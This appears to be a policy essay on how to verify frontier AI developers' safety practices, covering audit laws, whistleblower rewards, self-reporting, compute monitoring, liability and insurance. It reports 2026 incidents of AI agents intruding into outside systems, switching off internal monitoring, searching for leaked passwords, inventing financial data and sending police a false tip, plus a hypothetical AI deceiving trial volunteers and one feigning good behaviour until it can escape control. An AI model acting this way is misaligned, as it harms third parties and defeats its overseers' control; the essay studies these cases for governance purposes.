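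| Connecticut pilot | Law, with certification that helps in court | The developer | The developer | State consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | Presumably the department, by withdrawing approval |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, but only requires a study | Undecided | Undecided | A state agency, if legislators follow up | Undecided |
| California SB 813 | Law, with voluntary audits | The developer | The developer, at market rates | Government Operations Agency | The agency can end its designation, and the developer can hire another |
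| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration required from 2029 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Government Operations Agency, through a registry | The agency can strike it off |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | The developer | The developer | Federal licensing | Presumably the licensing authority |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Its law requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition. Virginia's law only directs a state commission to recommend how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess AI developers. Virginia legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

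AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut and a bill in Congress. Under the pilot, a certified company can use its certificate in its defence if sued, but the certificate does not fully protect it. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs. These IVOs would audit how the developers manage risks and report to federal overseers. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House in July 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

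California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, as the legislative record reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. The same essay wrongly states that the bill failed. But the law is much weaker than first proposed. An early version would have made courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

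SB 813 also does not require developers to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The grounds for suspension must include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

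The law bars an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result of its assessment. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor that reports a violation could still lose next year's contract. In the example of the audit firm with five clients, the fee for the current audit doesn't depend on what the auditor reports, yet hiding a violation is still profitable if the chance of discovery is below 20%. SB 813 does require auditors to reach conclusions free from the developer's control, and the agency could interpret this strictly, for example by requiring multi-year contracts that a developer can't cancel over a bad report.

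AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, covers auditors who check compliance with state law. From 2029, they will have to register before offering such audits. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and auditors may not punish their employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

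The bill's restriction on auditors taking jobs with developers they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterwards therefore still has a reason to please it.

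None of these measures appears to copy Gujarat's two central changes, random assignment of auditors and payment from a common pool. The states mostly try to protect auditors' independence through licensing and rules of conduct. Gujarat's old system had those too, including a three-year limit on working with the same plant, but false reporting was still widespread. California's new rules may do better if the agency checks auditors' work, but SB 813 does not require backchecks. The annual report it requires from each IVO covers methods, funding and governance, but not the accuracy of the IVO's audits.

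### Competing verifiers or a government agency?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that government agencies know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to buy their services. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes. Dean Ball compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

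Fathom's website describes a marketplace overseen by government in which certification is voluntary. But Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It also accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many.

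*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner essay by a member of Fathom, compares independent verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a company kept its word. The difference matters because a crash test doesn't depend on how much the company promised. The essay supports the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. But if IVOs under the act mainly audit each developer's own risk management, as AI Frontiers describes, their work would be closer to the audit than to the crash test.

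A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing to aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where firms do not have the final say on their own safety or honesty. But these examples support different institutions. In the United States, a government agency decides whether to approve a medicine, whereas a listed company hires and pays its own financial auditor. The medicines example supports a regulator at least as much as it supports private verifiers.

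AI Frontiers objects that, under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs, which gives the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. It prefers mandatory insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk. Bova and colleagues, who favour private regulators, also expect AI companies to pay more to regulators likely to give them good assessments. Competition could make this conflict of interest worse, since a developer choosing among five approved verifiers has a reason to pick the most lenient. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one honestly.

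A strict verifier could still win clients if customers, insurers or courts distrusted certificates from lenient ones. But they would need to be able to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, and the government in Bova and colleagues' model uses vigilant payments because it can't. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged more even in Gujarat, but the effect was far too weak to keep auditors honest.

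Private verifiers have a conflict of interest when they compete for developers as clients. They could remain private but compete instead for a public contract or for a larger share of assignments, with developers paying a levy into a common fund. This would keep some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want while preventing a developer from dismissing a verifier over an unfavorable report. The government would have to judge verifiers' quality, so it would need its own expertise.

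A government agency could also do the assessments itself. Its budget would not depend on pleasing a developer, and it could both audit developers and penalize them. Bova and colleagues' model partly supports this option. In the model, if an agency detects unsafe firms as often as good private regulators do, it deters all of the firms in the dilemma zone because it always keeps up its effort, whereas private regulators deter only some of them.

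Bova and colleagues still prefer private regulators, because the agency would slow firms down even when the risks are low. Private regulators would stop investing in such cases, because they could not change firms' behaviour and so would lose their payment. This advantage depends on the same narrow measure of welfare as before. The comparison also assumes that an agency could detect violations as well as private regulators could, which critics of government review doubt.

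An agency can fail in other ways. Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought its inspectors were not enforcing the rules. A government may also cut the agency's budget or appoint leaders friendly to the industry. And an agency rewarded for the violations it finds has the same reason to stop auditing as the regulator in the inspection game. But private verification still requires a capable agency to license the verifiers, check their work and act on what they report.

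### Too few assessors

All of these schemes need people who can examine a frontier model and interpret the results. The paper's 2024 version, by Bova and colleagues, describes three kinds of audit. Governance audits check whether a company follows set procedures, empirical audits measure the effects of systems already in use, and technical audits look for ways a model could fail. Existing rules mostly call for governance audits, which give no direct evidence of what a model can do. Technical audits of the largest models are very expensive and need experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

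Brundage and colleagues warn that if a law makes audits compulsory before there are enough qualified auditors, many audits may become mere checklist exercises. They say one of the most urgent problems is how to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality. They suggest accrediting auditors by speciality, letting several small organisations share an audit, and automating routine tests.

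Higher pay would help attract auditors. When the new system in Gujarat offered almost twice the usual fee, more auditors applied than it needed. But those auditors were already certified, whereas AI auditors would first have to recruit people with rare skills, often from the developers they would audit.

Rules on independence make it harder to find qualified auditors. A 12-month ban on auditors joining a developer reduces their temptation to please a future employer, but it may also discourage engineers from becoming auditors. A ban on auditing a former employer excludes the outsiders who know most about how that company works. A government could ease the problem by letting former employees advise an audit team without deciding its conclusions.

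Random assignment is also less useful when there are few auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants. Connecticut will approve at most five IVOs, and perhaps only one or two of them will be able to test a frontier model for biological weapons risk. A developer would then know which auditor to expect and could prepare for that auditor's usual methods.

But a shortage of auditors could make them more independent. An auditor with a waiting list can soon replace a client that leaves, so it loses little by reporting a violation. This works only if audits are compulsory, because under a voluntary scheme like California's, a developer that dislikes the available auditors can choose not to be audited.

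## Can insiders, suppliers and self-reports raise the chance of being caught?

Employees see things that an auditor might not know to ask about. If a safety test stops after two days instead of two weeks, someone at the developer knows. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Presumably some of those researchers knew of the weakness before any outsider did.

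A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people share it. If ten employees know about a skipped test and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. With 50 employees, the chance is 78%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues may fear the same manager, or each may wait for someone else to speak, so the true chance could be much lower.

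### What an employee stands to gain and lose

Reporting is worthwhile for an employee when

sR + M > qC

Here, s is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, R is the reward if it does, and M is what the employee would give up to do the right thing. Retaliation has probability q and costs the employee C, which includes lost salary, shares and future jobs.

Suppose an employee who reports has a 60% chance of facing retaliation that would cost them $4 million. The report has a 10% chance of leading to a $100 million sanction, and the employee would give up $300,000 to follow their conscience.

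| | Expected reward | Moral motive | Expected cost of retaliation | Net gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or protection | 0 | $0.3m | $2.4m | −$2.1m |
| Reward of 20% of the sanction | $2m | $0.3m | $2.4m | −$0.1m |
| Protection that cuts the chance of retaliation to 15% | 0 | $0.3m | $0.6m | −$0.3m |
| Both | $2m | $0.3m | $0.6m | +$1.7m |

Neither measure is quite enough alone, but together they make reporting clearly worthwhile. A reward of 30% of the penalty would be enough even without protection, but its value depends on the size of the penalty. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 10% chance of receiving that reward is worth at most $30,000.

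Shares can make up much of C at an AI company. Vox reported in 2024 that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. Even without such a clause, a dismissed employee loses any shares they have not yet earned, and court-awarded back pay may not cover that loss.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known reward scheme. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their information. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, credit the scheme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. Those figures don't give the odds for any one tip,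 because cases take years and many tips are worthless. But an employee who believed the chance was 47 in 24,980 would value a $10 million reward at about $19,000. The regulator therefore needs insiders with strong evidence to know that their odds are much better.

### Thirty whistleblowers

To learn why people report wrongdoing, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. They give a range where the record was unclear.

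At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, while 27% had a financial motive and at least 33% seemed to bear a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

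The low share of whistleblowers with financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also includes only people who spoke up successfully and became well known, so it leaves out any engineer who kept quiet for fear of dismissal or who would have spoken up for $5 million. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens to whistleblowers than of what would lead more people to speak up. On rewards, Beri and Baker rely on other research, including a review of experiments. The review found that payment makes people more likely to report, but it found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

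Whistleblowers may also speak too late to prevent harm. At least two-thirds of those in the sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But the misconduct lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuing and had a known end date. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

Two of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office concern money. The office should pay whistleblowers a large share of the sanction, and sanctions should exceed what the company gains by breaking the law. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the sanction unless it is very large, because they may give up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. The reward must still be smaller than the sanction, or an employee and a company could stage a violation, collect the reward and split the surplus.

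Four more recommendations would protect whistleblowers: a ban on retaliation, witness protection after threats of violence, anonymous tips and secure computer systems. The others are for enough staff, publicity, endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and a body that advises people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Such advice would be especially useful in AI, where a developer may have promised only to have "sufficiently minimised" a risk.

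### Unsafe but legal

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended whistleblower protections as one way to make developers more transparent. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, bans retaliation against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it, but the law offers no reward for reporting.

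SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test, must rely on other laws. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee believes that a rushed release will harm a few vulnerable users, that harm would fall below the threshold.

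This leaves a gap where conduct is unsafe but breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law protects employees only when they report a suspected violation of some law. SB 53 fills part of the gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework. But neither law clearly applies if an employee sees Anthropic ignore its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the danger falls short of catastrophic.

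The EU protects more people. Its AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act, and the directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can go directly to a public authority. If the employer then dismisses or demotes them, it must prove it had another reason. They can report conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as well as conduct that plainly breaks them, but a report must still relate to a relevant rule, and the directive offers no reward for reporting.

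An employee who misjudges these boundaries may lose protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and SB 53 overrides any policy that would block a protected report. But a researcher who wrongly believes that a danger meets the legal standard could be treated as an ordinary leaker. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. Separately, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to ensure that nobody suffers for reporting its "unlawful or harmful activities". That wording would also cover employees who report harm that isn't unlawful, but the letter does not change the law.

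### False reports and internal trust

Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a penalty. Like an auditor's mistakes, wrongful penalties reduce what a developer gains by complying. Preventing wrongful penalties takes staff, and critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would receive fewer tips, but it would need people who can tell a reckless test from a reasonable one, and auditors already have too few people with that skill.

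The damage to trust inside a company is harder to measure. A manager who fears a paid informant may show test results to fewer colleagues and write less down, which would hamper safety work and leave fewer possible witnesses. A reward tied to the size of the sanction could also tempt an employee to delay reporting while the violation grows.

Reward schemes can still encourage staff to report to the company first, however. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, although at least 83% eventually reported externally. The SEC encourages internal reporting by treating the date of the internal report as the date of the tip, provided the whistleblower goes to the SEC within 120 days. A developer that fixes the problems its staff raise would then have less to fear from a reward scheme than one that ignores them.

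### When a company reports itself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) analysed a different source of information in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A company that has broken a rule can stay silent and risk the full penalty, or report itself and pay a smaller one for certain. If r is the reduced penalty, a company that cares only about its average loss reports when

r ≤ p(F + L)

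The right-hand side is the expected penalty for not reporting. A government that sets r just below it can get violators to report without making violations much cheaper, and also saves the cost of investigating them.

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, has a 20% chance of being caught, and must pay a $100 million fine if it is. If it doesn't report the skipped test, it pays $20 million in fines on average.

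| Penalty after reporting | Does a violator report? | Average cost of a violation | Is skipping the test profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | Yes | $5m | Yes |
| $15m | Yes | $15m | No |
| $25m | No | $20m | No |

If the penalty for a self-reported violation is too small, a developer can profit by breaking the rule and reporting it, and if the penalty is too large, the developer won't report. Any penalty between $10 million and $20 million deters this developer from skipping the test on purpose, while still giving one that skipped it by mistake a reason to report.

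Reducing the fine may not be enough to make a developer report itself, because the regulator can't reduce the business it loses. Suppose the $100 million consists of a $60 million fine and $40 million in lost customers, who leave as soon as the company reports publicly. Reporting then costs at least $40 million, while silence still has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. The regulator could keep reports confidential, but then customers wouldn't know about the violation. Whistleblowers could instead raise the chance of detection. At 50%, silence has an expected cost of $50 million, so the developer would report publicly if the reduced fine were no more than $10 million. A manager who suspects that a colleague is about to contact the regulator also has a good reason to report first.

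Kaplow and Shavell's violators know what they have done, but an AI developer may not know what its models did. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an incident has occurred, a search costing $3 million would find it, and the regulator penalises unnoticed incidents as heavily as hidden ones. With a 20% detection probability and a $100 million fine, a company that does not search pays $10 million on average. Searching costs $3 million plus, on average, half the reduced penalty for reporting, so it is worthwhile only if that penalty is below $14 million. At the $15 million penalty in the table, a company would therefore report an incident it knew about but would not search for one.

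A request for records from the outside evaluator METR led Anthropic to discover an intrusion by one of its own models that its first search had missed. That search had found three intrusions but left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set while gathering the records for METR, and discovered the fourth intrusion in August 2026, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. The wider search found no other intrusion as serious.

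### Two companies' disclosures in 2026

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that, according to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's disclosure, so a rule requiring instant reporting would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

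The police website had marked Claude's false tip as spam, and the police knew nothing of it until Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without an outsider finding out, so its disclosure is evidence of candour, although concealment had become riskier since July. Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can check that judgement only where an organisation comes forward.

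OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant wiki in Germany in spring 2026 but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting summarised in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI had also signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits neither category neatly. SB 53 has a similar gap, since it generally treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

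On 16 September OpenAI published its own disclosure framework. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. An employee whom the teams overrule can appeal to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer.

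The framework came with six reports. In one case, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to other services, then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The earliest case dated from October 2025, and the public did not hear of it for 11 months. Firm deadlines improve on that, but OpenAI alone decides what qualifies and how much investigation a case needs. Executives who would bear much of the embarrassment also have the final say on appeals. Employees would have a stronger check on them if they could take the same case to a regulator.

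### Does using the reports in court discourage them?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites research OpenAI chose to publish, including its finding that agents could switch off monitoring inside the company.

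A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing less gives a prosecutor less to quote against the company. OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. If courts compare companies by how many incidents they report, the company that searches hardest for incidents will look the most careless.

But the 80 incidents are a poor example of a state punishing candour. California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusion that started the affair. If admitting an incident brought immunity, a developer could test recklessly and avoid punishment by reporting everything. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

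American environmental law offers a compromise. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of the fine but still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. In the example of the skipped test, the developer would repay the $10 million it saved. It would make no profit from the violation, but the penalty would be low enough to make searching for violations worthwhile. A company cannot get this discount if the authorities or someone else found the problem first.

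Under a similar rule, OpenAI might earn leniency for cases it published unprompted in September, but not for the Hugging Face intrusion or anything it revealed only in response to a subpoena. Prosecutors could also agree not to treat the number of incidents a developer promptly reports as evidence of carelessness. They could still pursue any serious incident using evidence they gathered themselves.

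### What suppliers can see

Companies that supply a developer's compute could also provide independent records, like those that make it hard for Danish employees to understate their pay. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long. For example, if Anthropic used a supplier's chips and the supplier could tell training from other work, the supplier might have been able to confirm whether Anthropic really waited until January to start its next large training run.

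*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to make such checks reliable. Security features built into chips could record what ran on them. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' electricity use, and an inspector could compare the results with what the developer declared. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the compute used, the developer would have to explain the rest. Cryptography and secure hardware could keep the model and data confidential during these checks.

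Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes much closer to being ready, though less certain to work.

The methods also suit large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of chips for several months, but a safety test may be far smaller. If a developer runs 100,000 chips 24 hours a day and a test needs 10,000 chip-hours, skipping the test changes one day's use by about 0.4%, which would probably look like normal variation on a meter. Even a perfect log could not show whether the test measured the right things or whether managers ignored the results.

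Cloud companies may also be reluctant to report on their customers. A frontier developer can be one of a cloud company's largest customers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers that rent their chips. A cloud company that volunteers damaging records could lose revenue and reduce the value of any stake it holds in the developer. Employers in Denmark report wages because the law requires it, and cloud companies would probably need a similar legal duty.

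## Can liability and insurance replace monitoring?

A liability rule makes a developer pay only after someone is hurt, so nobody has to watch the developer at work. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 2%. If the developer must pay for the whole accident, running the test saves it $20 million in damages on average. That gives it a reason to run the test even if no outsider could ever learn whether it did.

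That reasoning depends on strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that either rule can in principle produce the right amount of care. But strict liability requires a court to establish only the harm and who caused it, while negligence also requires it to determine how much care was reasonable and how much the defendant took.

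Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't easily find this out, so a negligence rule gives drivers no legal reason to check. Strict liability does, because drivers who check have fewer crashes to pay for. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how hard its testers tried to make a model misbehave. Strict liability can therefore replace monitoring, whereas a negligence rule only delays it until a trial, when the victims' lawyers try to reconstruct what the company did.

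A negligence rule also gives a developer too little reason to consider whether to release a model at all, since a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that care doesn't prevent. Weil, a law professor, illustrates this with a car crash in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay from the 2024 debate over a California AI bill. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

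A negligence standard can still be demanding, because courts need not accept an industry's usual practice as sufficient. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same logic, a developer could not excuse a skipped test by showing that its rivals skip it too, though victims would still have to discover that it had skipped the test.

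### Should the developer or the user pay?

Many harms involve both a developer and a professional who relies on its AI system. For example, a doctor might follow a diagnosis that the system based on an invented study. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, 2026) ask which of the two should pay for the harm. In their model, the developer chooses how much to invest in accuracy, and nobody else can see its choice. The doctor decides whether to buy the system, whether to spend time checking its advice, and whether to go ahead with a risky treatment.

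If the doctor is liable for the AI's mistakes, the doctor checks its output whenever checking is worth the time. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for mistakes and customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to check.

The table applies the paper's formulas to its example figures, in which harm to a patient is five times the treatment's value to the doctor. Reliability is the chance that the advice rests on sound information; otherwise, the advice is no better than a coin flip.

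| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Does the doctor check? | Reliability after investment | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | Yes | 50% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | Yes | 80% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 2.19 |

Joint profit also measures social welfare here, because the liable party compensates the patient in full. With these figures, making the doctor liable is better when starting reliability is between about 14% and 65%, and making the developer liable is better above that. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that making the user liable can be better only if it gets the user to check, and that making the developer liable is always better once the technology is reliable enough.

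The result depends on customers being unable to see accuracy. If they could, they would pay for it, and making the doctor liable would lead both sides to choose well. The case for making the doctor liable also weakens if courts can verify whether the doctor checked. The law could then make the developer pay only when the doctor had checked, which would encourage checking and still give the developer a reason to invest in accuracy.

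### Harms larger than the company

In the hallucination model, the liable party is assumed to be able to pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it may cause is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a company treats any damages above its assets as if they equaled its assets. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, but it would treat those losses as $100 million.

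Suppose a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $5 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.2%. That reduces society's expected harm by $5 billion. But a developer worth $800 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only $0.8 billion. The table adds the cost of the precaution to the expected harm or payments.

| | With the precaution | Without it |
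|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $11bn | $15bn |
| Cost to the developer under strict liability | $2.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Cost to the developer under negligence | $1bn | $2.4bn |

The developer skips the precaution under strict liability but takes it under negligence, because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Shavell finds that negligence generally works better when assets are limited for this reason.

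A negligence rule works here only if the court can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Strict liability, which needs no such monitoring, is therefore the weaker rule for the largest harms. A negligence rule can also fail. If the precaution had eliminated a 0.1% risk, a negligent developer would have faced only $0.8 billion in expected payments and would still have saved money by skipping the precaution.

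*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that, contrary to Shavell's ranking, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care requires money instead of effort. A court can't take money already spent on precautions, which in effect makes precautions cheaper. But Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this effect shrinks as harm becomes less likely. It makes almost no difference to a developer worth $800 billion that faces a 0.3% risk.

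A developer that could pay damages may still escape liability because nobody can prove it contributed to the harm. If a terrorist consulted three chatbots and several textbooks, the victims might never establish which of them mattered. Weil adds that nobody could sue over AI-generated misinformation, and that some causal chains are too long for a court to follow. For example, a company might publish technical details that help its rivals catch up, and so push another developer into a hasty release.

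Delay also weakens liability as a deterrent. At a discount rate of 10%, $1 billion in damages payable in ten years is worth $386 million today. If the victims also have a one-in-four chance of proving their case, the developer's expected cost falls to $96 million. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer skipped a test, but someone must still trace the harm to the developer.

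### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal.

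This works better when there are more near misses per catastrophe. If ten occur for every $5 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages for each near miss must be $500 billion, which the $800 billion developer could pay once. If a thousand occur, $5 billion each would be enough. If only two occur, the damages would have to be $2.5 trillion each, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly when near misses are rare, and suggests that governments might then have to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

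Near misses may be rarest where the danger is greatest because, as Weil points out, a more capable system might behave well until it had a real chance of escaping human control. Courts would also have to put a figure on a disaster that never happened, and two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Large punitive damages would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses that outsiders had not noticed.

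### What compulsory insurance could add

Insurance can replace the risk of a large but unlikely loss with an annual premium. If the premium falls when a developer takes precautions, the developer benefits at once. But a judgment-proof company, which couldn't pay the full damages it might owe, has little reason to buy enough cover. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 buys cover for a possible $100,000 judgment. Seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses the buyer would never have had to bear, so the law may have to make insurance compulsory.

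In the example of the $1 billion precaution, the developer's own assets already give it $0.8 billion of the incentive it needs, so lower premiums would have to supply the other $0.2 billion. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers a fair premium by $0.2 billion only if the policy covers at least $200 billion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's reported coverage limit at roughly $300 million, and the developer in the example would need more than 600 times as much.

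The insurer must also be able to see whether the developer takes the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can then reduce safety, because a company loses less from carelessness when an insurer pays for the damage. A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which would not weaken their incentive to be careful. But it would exclude smaller companies, including some whose work would do more good than harm.

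### Do insurers see more than regulators?

Insurers have often improved safety. Fire insurers founded the association that writes many of America's fire codes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits workers' compensation laws with bringing insurers' inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. An insurer can require a safety standard, charge careless customers more, inspect them, and refuse claims from customers that break the policy's terms. If it covers most of an industry, it also gains from safety research that each company would prefer to leave to its rivals.

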